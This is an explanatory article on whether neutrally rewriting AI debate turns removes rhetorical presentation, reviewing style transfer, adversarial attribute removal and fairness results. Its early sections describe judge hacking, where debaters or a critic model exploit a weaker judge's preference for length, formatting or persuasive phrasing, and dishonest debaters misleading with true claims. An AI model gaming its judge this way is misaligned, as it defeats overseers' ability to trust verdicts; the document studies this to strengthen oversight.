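# How cleanly rewriting removes presentation from a text: evidence from style transfer research and its bearing on AI debate

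## Why rewrite an argument before judging it, and how the result is measured

AI debate is a proposed way of supervising AI systems on questions that their supervisors could not answer alone. Two models argue for opposite answers, and a less capable judge, either a person or a weaker model, decides between them. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes it as a zero-sum game. Both debaters see the question and state an answer, then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge then reads the whole exchange and names a winner. Training pushes each debater toward whatever wins. In one example, a debater recommends a holiday in Bali, the opponent objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and the first debater replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge may have known neither fact beforehand but can follow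 each step. The method relies on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues leave to be tested by experiment.

Experiments so far partly support the idea. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technological developments before human judges with no expertise in them. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, while hearing from a single adviser did not improve accuracy. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 85% to 79%, a drop just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

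A debater trained on verdicts learns to win them, whether by sound argument or by other means. Irving and colleagues hoped that being convincing would come to mean finding subtle points and not "misleading salesmanship", but admitted that training a superhuman AI to be convincing sounds dangerous. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike and colleagues, 2018) lists as an open question whether people can judge accurately when the debaters are better than they are at persuasion and deception. This failure, in which a model learns to exploit the judge's biases, is now called judge hacking.

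In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to play both sides of a mathematics debate, with one side writing a solution and the other criticising it. On the whole, adding the critic made the judge harder to fool. But in early runs without a word limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the weaker AI judge favoured length. AI judges have similar weaknesses outside debate. Four of the five models in *Judging the Judges* (2026) strongly preferred text with headings and bullets to plain prose with the same content. In *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025), adding persuasive phrases to maths solutions raised their marks without making them more correct.

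One response is to have a third model, the rewriter, restate every turn in the same neutral style and show the judge only the restatement. Sarcasm, flattery, bold type and padding would then no longer help a debater win. In the closest published precursor, *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) ask whether people judge better when debaters keep to "calm, factual statements". If so, we could hold AI debaters to that style, though Irving and Askell add that the opposite could be true. Under such a rule, the judge would still read text written by debaters who are trying to win, whereas a rewriter has no incentive to win unless it is trained on the verdicts.

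Rewriting makes the verdict depend on the rewriter. If the rewriter drops a premise or softens a decisive objection, the judge rules on a different argument from the one the debater made. The word limits used by Kenton and colleagues caused a smaller version of this problem. Capping critiques at 150 words stopped the critic from exploiting length, but it also kept the critic from explaining some points as fully as the judge might have needed. The proposal therefore depends on how much presentation a rewrite removes and how much content it loses. Machine-learning researchers have measured both for years in other settings, in work on text style transfer.

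### Content, presentation and the disputed border

Text style transfer means rewriting a text to change one attribute of its manner, such as formality or tone, while keeping its meaning the same. Troiano, Velutharambath and Klinger (2021), in *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text*, express the task as learning p(t′ | s, t), the probability of a new text t′ given the original text t and a desired attribute s. One of their examples turns the formal "Please, let us know of your needs" into "What do you want?"

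Many style transfer systems work in two steps, as Liu and Koehn (2026) describe in *RT-SFT*. They first remove as much style as possible from the input, for instance by translating it into another language and back, and then rewrite the result in the target style. Neutral rewriting for a debate uses only the first step. Liu and Koehn object to using a prompted language model for this step because the model's own style carries over into the result. In practice, then, a "neutral" text is one in some model's default style. That may matter less for a debate, as long as both sides end up in the same style.

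Content is the claims, reasons and evidence in a text, and how they connect. Presentation is everything else a reader can react to, including wording, tone, format, length, order and emphasis. These definitions are hard to apply, and researchers draw the line in different places. Mir and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Style Transfer for Text*, separate style words from content words and concede that this is a simplification. In their example, "What a nice café", "café" counts as content, but someone choosing where to have lunch might say that "nice" is the content.

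Subramanian, Lample and colleagues (2018), in *Multiple-Attribute Text Style Transfer*, define content as anything in a text that does not depend on the attribute they want to change, so what counts as content varies with the task. When their system rewrites a relaxed social media post as an annoyed one, an evening of Star Wars by the Christmas tree becomes an evening of The Voice by the computer. Their definition can allow this change because what people do with their evenings varies with their mood, even though the rewrite describes a different evening and so changes the content in the ordinary sense.

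Citations are hard to classify as presentation or content. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) follows the usual convention in research on AI judges and calls a judge biased if it gives systematically different scores to texts that differ only in "semantics-irrelevant surface attributes". One attribute it tests is an academic-style citation that a model inserts to suit the topic. Yet a citation asserts that a source exists and supports the claim. Removing citations during rewriting therefore takes evidence away from an honest debater, but keeping them also preserves the fabricated ones.

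Words like "certainly" and "perhaps" raise the same difficulty, because they affect both an argument's tone and what it claims. Irving and colleagues suggest that when an argument combines several pieces of weak evidence, debaters should state how confident they are in each point, so that the opponent can attack overstatement. A rewriter that evened out the tone would then delete part of the claim.

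### Three measures and a joint score

Researchers usually grade a rewrite on style strength, content preservation and fluency. Style strength is how far the target attribute has changed. To measure it, researchers commonly train a classifier to tell the two styles apart, run it on the rewrites and report the share it assigns to the new style, as the overview *Text Style Transfer* (2024) describes.

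Content preservation is how much of the original meaning survives. Many researchers measure it with BLEU, a machine translation metric that counts overlapping words and phrases, comparing the rewrite with its source or with a human-written version. Liu and Koehn still pair a style classifier with BLEU in 2026. Others compare embeddings (lists of numbers that a model computes to represent a sentence's meaning), check whether the original and the rewrite entail each other, or ask people or models for ratings. Ratings depend on where the rater draws the disputed line between style and content. *Text Style Transfer Evaluation Using Large Language Models* (2023) includes a prompt for a model to score content "ignoring any differences in style or formatting", so the model must decide what counts as style. Fluency is whether the rewrite reads as if a person wrote it.

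A rewriter can score perfectly on two of the three measures, style, content and fluency, and still be useless. If it returns its input unchanged, it preserves the content and fluency but doesn't change the style. It can also get perfect style and fluency scores by giving the same stock sentence in the target style for every input, which loses the content. Averaging each score over a whole test set can hide such failures, because a system can score well on style for some sentences and on content for others. Krishna and colleagues (2020), in *Reformulating Unsupervised Style Transfer as Paraphrase Generation*, built a deliberately naive system like this for comparison. For each input, it randomly chooses whether to copy the input or retrieve an existing sentence in the target style.

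In a hypothetical example, two rewriters each restate ten debate turns in fluent prose, and a checker passes or fails each restatement on style and on content.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Turns with neutral style and content kept | 6 | 2 |
| Turns with neutral style but content lost | 0 | 4 |
| Turns with old style but content kept | 0 | 4 |
| Turns with old style and content lost | 4 | 0 |
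| Style strength | 60% | 60% |
| Content preservation | 60% | 60% |
| Fluency | 100% | 100% |
| Joint score | 60% | 20% |

Both systems have the same three averages, but the joint score, which credits a restatement only if it passes on style, content and fluency at once, is three times as high for System A. This difference would matter a good deal in a debate, because System B leaves the rhetoric intact in four turns and damages the argument in four. If the turns with intact rhetoric all belong to one debater, that debater gains a stylistic advantage that they may not have had before the rewriting.

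Krishna and colleagues' joint score J does the same with graded marks. It multiplies each sentence's marks for style, similarity of meaning and fluency, then averages the products across sentences. On formality rewriting, their system averaged 67.7 for style, 72.5 for similarity and 90.4 for fluency, out of 100. The geometric mean of those averages is 76.3, while J is 45.5.

Most of that gap arises because the product of three fractions is smaller than any of them. The product of the three averages is 44.4, close to the J of 45.5, so success on the three counts coincided about as often as it would if they were independent. (In the invented example, the product of the averages is 36%, and J is well above that for System A and well below it for System B.) J also guards against optimizing a single measure. When Krishna and colleagues let the system choose its words more randomly, style accuracy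 rose to 76.8 but J fell to 38.3.

### The fresh-classifier test

A high score for style strength means that a classifier trained on ordinary texts labels the rewrites with the target style. The original attribute may still be present in another form. For example, a rewriter might turn every angry objection into "the speaker disagrees" and every mild one into "the speaker does not agree". Both phrases are neutral, so a classifier trained to detect anger from insults and exclamation marks would find none. But anyone who compared enough originals with their rewrites could learn which phrase indicates an angry original.

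The fresh-classifier test checks for this kind of residual signal. The experimenter takes texts with a known attribute, rewrites them all, and trains a new classifier to predict the original attribute from the rewrites alone. If the classifier does better than chance on rewrites it was not trained on, some information about the attribute has survived. This test is stricter than asking whether a text looks neutral, because the classifier can use any regularity, including ones that the rewriter introduced and that no reader would think of as style.

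Subramanian and colleagues applied this test inside a style transfer model, to the numbers into which the model encodes a sentence before writing it out again, but the same reasoning applies to finished text. They pointed out that if any classifier recovers the attribute, the attribute is present, but a classifier's failure doesn't prove it is absent, because the classifier may have been too weak or badly trained.

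A positive result does not show that presentation sways the judge, because a pattern that a classifier extracts from thousands of examples may not influence someone who reads one transcript. However, a debater that trains against the same judge for thousands of rounds might learn to use the pattern. The attributes worth testing for are presentational ones, such as whether the original was aggressive or heavily formatted. If a classifier could tell from the rewrites which debater was defending the true answer, that would be good news, since the judge's task is to find this out.

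### What a faithful rewrite has to keep

Better rewriters cannot get around one limit. Let x be the original text, m(x) its meaning and r(x) the rewrite. Suppose that a signal s depends only on the meaning, so that s = f(m(x)) for some function f. If the rewrite is faithful, a reader can recover the meaning from it, which is to say that some function g gives g(r(x)) = m(x). Then

s = f(m(x)) = f(g(r(x))),

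and the signal is still available to anyone who understands the rewrite.

Often the meaning of a text partly predicts a signal. The best guess from a faithful rewrite is then at least as good as the best guess from the meaning alone and, if the rewriter works only from the original, no better than the best guess from the original. Good rewriting can reduce the residual signal to what the meaning alone predicts, but reducing it further means losing content.

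Some of what misleads judges belongs to that floor. *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates about physics problems at OpenAI in 2019. Dishonest debaters broke a problem down in the wrong way, then made claims that were individually true but led, within that framework, to the wrong answer. A rewriter that restates each claim accurately also reproduces the misleading framework. Neutral wording also doesn't address belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already accepts its conclusion, which Irving and colleagues list first among their worries.

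Rewriting is more likely to counter a judge's preference for long critiques, at least where the extra length is padding. It can remove some appeals to emotion but not others. A report that a drug has killed forty children is shocking however plainly it is written, but if the text calls the drug's maker a butcher, a rewriter can take the insult out. How much of a reader's reaction comes from meaning and how much from wording is therefore an empirical question, and the answer may differ between attributes. Sentiment in product reviews is a hard case, because whether the customer liked the product is a large part of what a review means.

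## Sentiment rewriting: attributes that seemed removed could be recovered

From 2017 to 2019, much of the research on style transfer tried to turn negative customer reviews into positive ones, or the reverse, while leaving the rest of the text unchanged. Reviews come with star ratings, so researchers could label hundreds of thousands of sentences without paying anyone to read them. But reviews rarely come in pairs that differ only in sentiment, so the models had no correct rewrites to imitate.

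Shen, Lei and colleagues (2017), in *Style Transfer from Non-Parallel Text by Cross-Alignment*, used Yelp restaurant reviews. They labelled reviews rated above three stars as positive and those rated below three as negative, and gave each sentence its review's label. They knew this was crude, because many sentences in a negative review only give background, so they dropped reviews of more than ten sentences, where background is more common. They also dropped sentences of more than 15 words, which left about 350,000 positive sentences and 250,000 negative ones.

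### Training an encoder to hide the sentiment

Their model has an encoder, which turns a sentence x and its sentiment label y into a list of numbers z, and a decoder, which writes a sentence from z and a label. To turn a complaint into praise, the user encodes it with the label "negative" and decodes it with the label "positive". This should work well if z holds the content and nothing about the sentiment. Otherwise the decoder can reproduce the old sentiment from z despite the new label. To remove the sentiment from z, Shen and colleagues added a discriminator, a small classifier trained to predict y from z, and trained the encoder to make those predictions fail.

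The training objective is

min over encoder and decoder, max over discriminator: L_rec − λ·L_adv.

L_rec, the reconstruction loss, is the average of −log p(x | z, y). It is small when the decoder, given z and the original label, assigns a high probability to the original sentence. This term helps preserve the content, because the decoder cannot reproduce a sentence about cold tacos if z contains no information about tacos.

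The adversarial loss, L_adv, is the average of −log D(y | z), where D(y | z) is the probability that the discriminator gives to the true label, so it is small when the discriminator predicts sentiment well. L_adv has a minus sign in the full expression, so the discriminator maximises the expression by making L_adv small. The encoder minimises the same expression, which rewards it for making sentiment hard to predict. The weight λ sets how much reconstruction accuracy can be traded for this, and Shen and colleagues set it to 1.

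If z held no information about sentiment, and positive and negative sentences were equally common, no discriminator could do better than 50% on new sentences. But a discriminator scoring 50% does not prove that the sentiment has gone.

With the discriminator applied to z, a separate sentiment classifier assigned only 48.3% of the rewrites to the new sentiment. Shen and colleagues then moved the adversarial training to the decoder. They used two discriminators to compare the decoder's internal states when it writes rewrites with its states when it reproduces real sentences that already had the new sentiment, which raised the figure to 78.4%. Human judges found that the improved model had changed the sentiment and kept the content in only 41.5% of cases.

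In some failures, the model changed details unrelated to sentiment. It turned "i love the ladies here!" into "i hate the doctor here!", and a visit with "my wife and her grandmother" into a visit with "my wife and her son". *Structured Content Preservation for Unsupervised Text Style Transfer* (2018) reports that the same model rewrote "the menudo here is perfect" as "the terrible here is awkward", which removed the name of the dish along with the praise.

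### A new classifier finds the sentiment again

Subramanian and colleagues tested whether adversarial training removes sentiment from z. They trained a model patterned on the one in *Style Transfer in Text* (2017), which also uses a discriminator against the encoder. They repeated the training with different values of λ, then ran the fresh-classifier test on z. The new classifier had the same architecture as the discriminator but was trained from scratch on the output of the finished encoder.

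| Weight λ on the adversarial loss | Discriminator's accuracy | New classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.5% | 93.8% |
| 0.001 | 85.0% | 92.6% |
| 0.01 | 75.5% | 91.3% |
| 0.03 | 61.2% | 93.5% |
| 0.1 | 57.6% | 94.5% |
| 1 | 52.8% | 86.1% |
| 10 | 51.9% | 85.2% |

As λ rises, the discriminator's accuracy falls almost to 50%, which looks like successful removal. But the new classifier's accuracy barely drops until λ reaches 1, and even at the highest weight it recovers the sentiment 85% of the time. At λ = 0.1 it is slightly more accurate than with no adversarial training. A classifier given the original sentences reached 97.7%. The discriminator was scored on training data and the new classifier on test data, which should, if anything, favor the discriminator.

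Subramanian and colleagues concluded that a model can change an attribute without first removing it from z, and they dropped the discriminator. Their replacement borrows back-translation from machine translation. The model takes a review x with label y and rewrites it with some other label, which gives x̃. It then receives x̃ and the original label y, and must reproduce x. Its own imperfect rewrite thus becomes the input of a training pair whose correct output is a real review. The full objective is

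L = λ_AE · mean[−log p(x | e(x_c), y)] + λ_BT · mean[−log p(x | e(x̃), y)],

where e is the encoder and x_c is a copy of x with some words missing and others out of order. The first term teaches the model to write fluent text and to use the label, since the missing words may be the ones that carried the sentiment. The second term trains it on the rewriting task itself. Nothing in the objective penalises sentiment in z. The decoder only has to overwrite the old sentiment with the one that the label asks for.

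On a common test set of Yelp sentences, one version of the model gave 85% of its rewrites the intended sentiment, compared with 72% for the system of Shen and colleagues. Its BLEU score against human-written rewrites was 24.2, compared with 6.8. Human raters agreed that 70% of the model's rewrites had the intended sentiment and rated its content preservation 3.67 out of 5. Even rewrites by people scored only 81% and 4.01 on these two measures.

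Subramanian and colleagues also tried putting the discriminator back into the new model. On full-length reviews, style strength went from 87% to 86%, and the BLEU overlap between the rewrite and its source fell from 54.5 to 45.5. The adversarial term apparently made the rewrites lose some content without strengthening the style.

### The same failure with race, gender and age

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, found a similar gap in a system that does no rewriting. They worried that automated credit or hiring decisions based on a person's writing would indirectly draw on the person's race or gender. No suitable public data existed, so they used tweets and two harmless tasks: predicting whether a tweet originally contained a happy or an unhappy emoji, and predicting whether it mentioned another user. They deleted the emojis and mentions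 before giving the tweets to the network.

An encoder turned each tweet into a vector, a classifier used that vector to do the task, and a discriminator used it to try to predict the author's race, gender or age group. After training, a new classifier with the same architecture as the discriminator tried to predict the same attribute from the trained encoder's vectors.

For race, Elazar and Goldberg took 166,000 training tweets from a corpus whose race labels were inferred from each author's location and words. They used African-American English and Standard American English as proxies for Black and white authors. They call this an extreme case because the labels depend heavily on wording. For gender and age, they used 160,000 tweets from a collection covering 436 people, whose details annotators had looked up on LinkedIn. They balanced all the data so that guessing would give 50% accuracy.

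| Task and hidden attribute | Trained directly to predict the attribute | New classifier, no adversarial training | New classifier, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emoji sentiment, race | 83.9% | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mentions, race | 83.9% | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mentions, gender | 67.7% | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mentions, age | 64.8% | 59.4% | 57.3% |

In all four cases the discriminator finished at around 50% accuracy. The amount that adversarial training removed varied a good deal. It cut the new classifier's advantage over guessing by more than half in the emoji task, but by only about a sixth for gender.

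These accuracies are much lower than the 85% that Subramanian and colleagues found for sentiment. A classifier that is right 56% of the time reveals little about any one author, but even a small edge like this could be useful to a debater during training.

Elazar and Goldberg tried several ways to strengthen the discriminator. Making it larger helped with gender and age but not with race. Raising its weight helped in some cases, but at the highest setting the emoji classifier did no better than guessing. Using five discriminators at once lowered the recovery of race from 56.0% to 54.8%, while accuracy on the emoji task was 63.8%, compared with 67.4% without adversarial training. With ten discriminators, the network failed to learn the task at all. The lowest recovery rate for age was 53.2%, with accuracy on the mention task down from 74.7% to 69.0%. No setting worked best in every case, and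 none removed the attributes completely.

In a harder version, the attribute correlated with the task. For example, 80% of the tweets in one sentiment class came from one group, compared with 20% in the other class. Without adversarial training, the new classifier recovered race 73.5% of the time. One discriminator brought this down to 60.6%, and five to 58.6%. Debates may resemble this version more than the balanced one, because some features of style probably correlate with being right.

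The encoder might have overfitted, removing the attribute from the tweets it was trained on but not from new ones. To check this, Elazar and Goldberg trained the new classifier on 90% of the training tweets and tested it on the other 10%. It still reached between 58% and 64%, so the attribute could be recovered even from the training tweets. Rare words seem to explain part of the leak. Tweets for which the new classifiers consistently recovered the author's race contained rarer words than tweets on which the classifiers split evenly, and the discriminator has few chances to remove a word that seldom appears in training.

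### Why a fooled discriminator proves little

In both experiments the new classifier had the same architecture as the discriminator, so a more powerful model doesn't explain its success. During training, the discriminator has to predict the attribute from vectors that keep changing in response to it, while the new classifier learns from an encoder that no longer changes.

Suppose an encoder stores sentiment in the sign of one number, plus for positive reviews and minus for negative ones. Once the discriminator learns this rule, the encoder swaps the signs, and the discriminator is wrong about every review until it learns the new rule. The encoder then swaps them again. Over all of training, the discriminator might be right half the time, even though a new classifier trained on the number at any fixed point could learn to identify the sentiment perfectly. Real encoders are more complicated,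 but the discriminator's accuracy in Elazar and Goldberg's experiments fluctuated around 50% in a similar way.

The same problem appears in newer work outside language. In *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*, Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026) trained a network to estimate the age of mice from gene activity, with an adversarial term meant to hide background attributes of the samples, such as tissue type and laboratory equipment. The term seemed to work during training, but afterwards logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, still recovered considerable information about these attributes. Giving the adversarial term more weight reduced the leak in most cases but didn't end it. Paul and colleagues say a further cause is that hiding an attribute interferes with prediction when the attribute correlates with what the network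 has to predict.

All of these tests were run on numbers inside a model, whereas a debate judge would read finished text. If a decoder works only from z and is always told to write neutrally, its text cannot carry more information about the original style than z does, so removing that information from z also keeps it out of the text. Any style information left in z may still not reach the text, because the decoder may ignore it, as Subramanian and colleagues hoped theirs would. They graded their finished rewrites for style strength but didn't test whether the original style could be recovered from them. The closest evidence on finished text comes from attempts to identify who wrote a passage after a model has rewritten it.

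A prompted language model, the most likely rewriter for a debate, has no discriminator either, so the result applies mainly to how rewriters are tested. If developers tune a rewriter until a detector no longer flags aggressive or flattering language, they are using the detector as a discriminator, and passing its check is weak evidence that the aggression or flattery is gone. Elazar and Goldberg recommend checking with a separately trained classifier, preferably on data not used in training.

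### Whether sentiment is style at all

Some researchers object that sentiment rewriting is not style transfer. Tikhonov and Yamshchikov (2018), in *What is wrong with style transfer for texts?*, compare "this place has great candy" with "this place has awful candy". Most readers would say that the style is the same and the meaning is different. If sentiment is style, the content of the first sentence is "this place has candy". But then "this place has cotton candy" keeps all the content and is neutral, so it is as good a neutral rewrite as "this place has average candy", which is absurd. Tikhonov and Yamshchikov propose that an attribute should count as style only if any relevant information can be expressed in any value of it. A writer can report a burnt pizza formally or informally, but can't call it awful in a positive review without changing what the review says.

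Troiano and colleagues agree with them, though they still call sentiment a style for convenience. Krishna and colleagues call sentiment rewriting "attribute transfer" and left sentiment out of their experiments for this reason. The case for treating sentiment as style is mostly convention. The overview *Text Style Transfer* explains that researchers in the field tend to treat as style whatever attribute the labels in their data distinguish, and sentiment has plenty of labelled data. Troiano and colleagues add that rewriting sentiment has commercial uses and that changing a few words is often enough to flip it.

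The objection seems right, at least for reviews, and it limits what we can learn about debates from these experiments. If a rewriter must change the meaning to change the sentiment, then its failure to preserve meaning isn't evidence that neutral rewriting would do as badly. Some of the sentiment that the new classifier recovered was presumably content, too. For example, "the soup arrived cold after an hour" contains no word of opinion, but readers can tell that the review is negative.

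This objection does not explain why the discriminator scored 52% and the new classifier scored 85%. Both took the same z as input, so any sentiment in it, whether content or style, was available to both.

The demographic results are also less affected by it, since a tweet rarely states its author's age or race. But even there, content and presentation are hard to separate. The new classifiers, for example, consistently attributed a tweet about spending two hours on Spanish homework to a white author, probably because of its topic, which a faithful rewrite would have to keep.

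### What perfect removal would cost

When an attribute goes together with the truth, removing every trace of it makes mistakes unavoidable. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved a lower bound on them. Their subject was fairness in decisions about people, but the theorem applies to anything that falls into two groups. Let A be the group, let Y be the correct answer, either 0 or 1, and call the share of cases in a group where Y = 1 its base rate. If a representation carries no information about A, any predictor that uses it must answer 1 equally often in both groups. Its error rates in the two groups then satisfy

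Err₀ + Err₁ ≥ |P(Y=1 | A=0) − P(Y=1 | A=1)|.

To prove this, let q be the share of cases in which the predictor answers 1, which is the same for both groups, and let p₀ and p₁ be the base rates, the shares in which the correct answer is 1. The predictor must then be wrong in at least |p₀ − q| of the cases in the first group and at least |p₁ − q| of those in the second. For any q, these two bounds sum to at least |p₀ − p₁|.

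Suppose that arguments citing a source are right 70% of the time and other arguments 40% of the time, and that a rewriter removes all information about which arguments had a citation. The judge must then accept the same share of both kinds. A judge who accepts 70% of each could be right about every argument that had a citation, but would wrongly accept at least 30% of the others. A judge who accepts 40% of each could be right about all the others, but would wrongly reject at least 30% of the arguments that had a citation. Accepting 55% of each gives an error rate of at least 15% in both groups. However capable the judge, the two error rates sum to at least 30%, so at least one of them is 15% or higher.

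A good judge cannot avoid the bound by ignoring citations and weighing the reasons, because right arguments have a citation more often than wrong ones. If the rewritten text lets the judge tell right arguments from wrong ones, it also lets the judge guess which ones had a citation. To remove every trace of the citations, the rewriter would therefore have to blur the difference between right and wrong arguments. A rewriter that deletes the citation and keeps the reasoning does not do this, so the bound does not fully apply to it. Such a rewriter would and should fail a strict fresh-classifier test for citations, because the reasoning it keeps helps predict which arguments had one.

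If an attribute is unrelated to being right, the base rates are equal and the bound is zero. For example, if sarcastic arguments are right as often as sincere ones, the theorem does not imply that removing the sarcasm would make the judge less accurate.

Zhao and Gordon also cover partial removal, which lowers the minimum sum of the errors by the difference between the two acceptance rates. If the judge in the example accepted 60% of the arguments that had citations and 45% of the others, the minimum would fall from 0.30 to 0.15.

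They tested the tradeoff on US census records from 1994, training a network to predict who earned at least $50,000 a year while a discriminator was trained to detect gender. In the data, 31.0% of the men and 11.3% of the women earned that much. Without the discriminator, the rates at which the network predicted a high income for men and women differed by 18.9 percentage points, and its two error rates summed to 0.275. With an adversarial weight of 5, the difference fell to 3.2 points and the sum rose only to 0.295. Increasing the weight to 50 reduced the difference by just another 0.4 points, to 2.8, but raised the sum to 0.360.

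A follow-up, *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019), considers a different goal, accuracy parity, which requires the same error rate in both groups. A perfect predictor meets it even when the base rates differ. In a debate, this would mean checking whether the judge makes mistakes equally often on arguments that originally had citations and on those that did not, without requiring the two kinds to be indistinguishable.

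## Formality rewriting and the trade-off between changing style and keeping meaning

Formality is a better test case for neutral rewriting than sentiment, because it meets the criterion that Tikhonov and Yamshchikov proposed for style. Researchers also have a large training set of informal sentences that people rewrote by hand.

Rao and Tetreault (2018), in *Dear Sir or Madam, May I Introduce the GYAFC Dataset*, introduced Grammarly's Yahoo Answers Formality Corpus (GYAFC), which contains about 110,000 pairs of informal and formal sentences. They took sentences from the two most informal subject areas of the question-and-answer forum Yahoo Answers, Entertainment & Music and Family & Relationships, and left out questions, sentences with web links, and anything shorter than 5 or longer than 25 words. A classifier picked out informal sentences, and workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk wrote one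 formal version of each, while four experts reviewed the results and rejected poor ones. For the test set, 85 workers with perfect records on the task supplied four formal versions of every sentence, so an automatic metric can compare a system's output with several acceptable answers.

### What people change when they write formally

Rao and Tetreault read a sample of the rewrites and counted the kinds of edits. About 47% of the rewrites rephrased something, 46% corrected capitalization, 40% changed the punctuation, 26% dropped fillers such as "well", 15% completed a fragment, and 12% expanded contractions. Many of these edits are mechanical and remove no content.

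The rephrasing did more to change the meaning. "I've watched it and it is AWESOME!!!!" became "I viewed it and I believe it is a quality program", which tones down the praise and adds "I believe". "Wow, I am very dumb in my observation skills" became "I do not have good observation skills", a milder admission. One worker mistakenly turned "it would be me singing operah" into "It would be a singing opera".

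Other workers rated how well such rewrites kept the meaning, on a scale from 1 (completely dissimilar) to 6 (completely equivalent). The human rewrites averaged 4.57, between "roughly equivalent" and "mostly equivalent". Formality is close to pure manner, yet people who were trying to keep the meaning did not keep all of it. In a debate, swapping "awesome" and "quality" could change whether evidence seems strong or only adequate.

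### More formal, less faithful

Rao and Tetreault tested five automatic systems on the corpus. One applied hand-written rules, such as capitalising the first word, expanding contractions and shortening "nooooo" to "no". Another used phrase-based machine translation, which treats informal English as a foreign language and replaces short phrases with equivalents learned from the pairs. The other three used neural translation. The baseline learned from about 50,000 pairs, a second version could also copy words from the input, and a "combined" version had about a million extra pairs generated by the phrase-based system. Five workers judged each output for 500 test sentences from Entertainment & Music.

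| Version | Formality (−3 to 3) | Meaning kept (1 to 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Original informal sentence | −1.23 | – |
| Rules | −0.59 | 4.85 |
| Phrase-based | −0.19 | 4.64 |
| Neural, combined | −0.16 | 4.46 |
| Neural with copying | 0.02 | 3.48 |
| Neural baseline | 0.05 | 3.55 |
| Human rewrite | 0.38 | 4.57 |

The automatic systems that produced more formal text nearly always lost more meaning. The neural baseline scored 0.64 points higher than the rule-based system on formality but 1.30 points lower on meaning, which put its average output below "roughly equivalent". When workers ranked the systems overall, they put the two more aggressive neural systems last, below even the rule-based system.

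A system's place on this curve depends mostly on how much of the sentence it changes. The rules change only what is on their lists. The neural baseline rewrites the whole sentence. It produced some good formal wording in short sentences, but in long ones it drastically changed the meaning and left out content.

The trade-off between formality and meaning is not fixed, however. The human rewrites were the most formal of all and kept about as much meaning as the phrase-based system. In the other subject area, Family & Relationships, Rao and Tetreault found that the neural baseline and the combined version were about equally formal, at 0.19 and 0.20, but the combined version, which had about 2.4 million extra training pairs, scored 4.69 for meaning against the baseline's 3.88. Making fewer changes keeps more meaning but leaves the text less formal, whereas better training can keep more meaning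 at the same level of formality.

### How the measures mislead

Those ratings came from people, but most later work relies on automatic scores. A system can score well on BLEU by leaving the text unchanged. Against the human rewrites of the Entertainment & Music sentences, the informal originals scored 50.7 and the neural baseline only 56.6. Rao and Tetreault also used a model to measure similarity of meaning, but its scores agreed poorly with human ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The scores from their formality classifier agreed somewhat better, at 0.47.

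The scores also vary when the same method is retrained. Tikhonov, Shibaev and colleagues (2019), in *Style Transfer for Texts*, trained several sentiment rewriters on Yelp reviews from scratch five times each. Style accuracy varied by up to 5 percentage points between runs of the same design, and BLEU by up to 8. Some of the leading systems were within each other's margins of error, so a single run could not show which was better.

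Tikhonov and colleagues then showed how to cheat on the scores. They replaced each output that a style classifier marked as a failure with the passing output from the same batch that shared the most words with the input. This raised style accuracy to 100%. BLEU against the inputs stayed within the margin of error, and BLEU against human rewrites rose, even though the substituted sentences were rewrites of different reviews.

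Krishna and colleagues reviewed 23 style transfer papers in *Reformulating Unsupervised Style Transfer as Paraphrase Generation* and found that few guarded against such failures. Fifteen measured meaning by word overlap, and only ten measured fluency. Nine of those ten used perplexity, which measures how predictable the text is to a language model and can give good scores to unnatural sentences made of common words. Only five papers combined their measures into one score, and only three scored each sentence on all the measures before averaging, as the joint score J does.

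To show that this matters, Krishna and colleagues ran their naive system on GYAFC, with the share of copied inputs set at 40%. The geometric mean of its average scores was 58.9, slightly above the 58.7 for the model of Subramanian and colleagues and the 58.5 for a leading model from 2020. On J, the naive system scored only 7.3, while the two real models scored 20.0 and 18.6. Human raters accepted fewer than a quarter of the real models' formality rewrites as paraphrases of the input, although a classifier judged 78% of them to be in the right style.

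Using a language model as the grader solves only part of the problem. *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* (Jangra, Sarrafzadeh et al., 2025) tested how often several metrics correctly picked which of two texts was closer in style to a reference text. GPT-4.1 was right 96% of the time when one candidate came from a different kind of writing, such as an email instead of a song lyric, and 81% when the candidates were by different authors in the same genre. When a model had written both candidates, only one of them in imitation of the author, GPT-4.1 was right 68% of the time, which was not significantly better than BLEU at 63%. A debate rewriter's output is also model-written, so a model grader could easily miss small differences in style between restatements.

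### Paraphrasing a text to strip its style

Krishna and colleagues proposed a system that uses a paraphraser to strip a sentence of its style. A second model, trained separately for the style the user wants, then rewrites the paraphrase in that style.

To build the paraphraser, they fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model from 2019, on pairs of English sentences, one of which was translated from a Czech version of the other. They kept about 75,000 of 51 million pairs, choosing those whose sentences meant the same thing but differed a good deal in vocabulary and word order. They trained the second model to turn each paraphrase back into the original sentence, so it had to learn what the paraphraser had taken out.

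Krishna and colleagues tested how well paraphrasing removes style, using a collection of eleven styles that included Shakespeare, the Bible, tweets, song lyrics and transcripts of phone calls. A classifier trained on the original sentences identified the style of new ones 88.9% of the time, but only 42.5% of the time after paraphrasing. When they retrained the classifier on paraphrased sentences, its accuracy rose to 65.8%. About half of the 46-point drop therefore came from the original classifier's unfamiliarity with paraphrased text, which still carried style information in another form.

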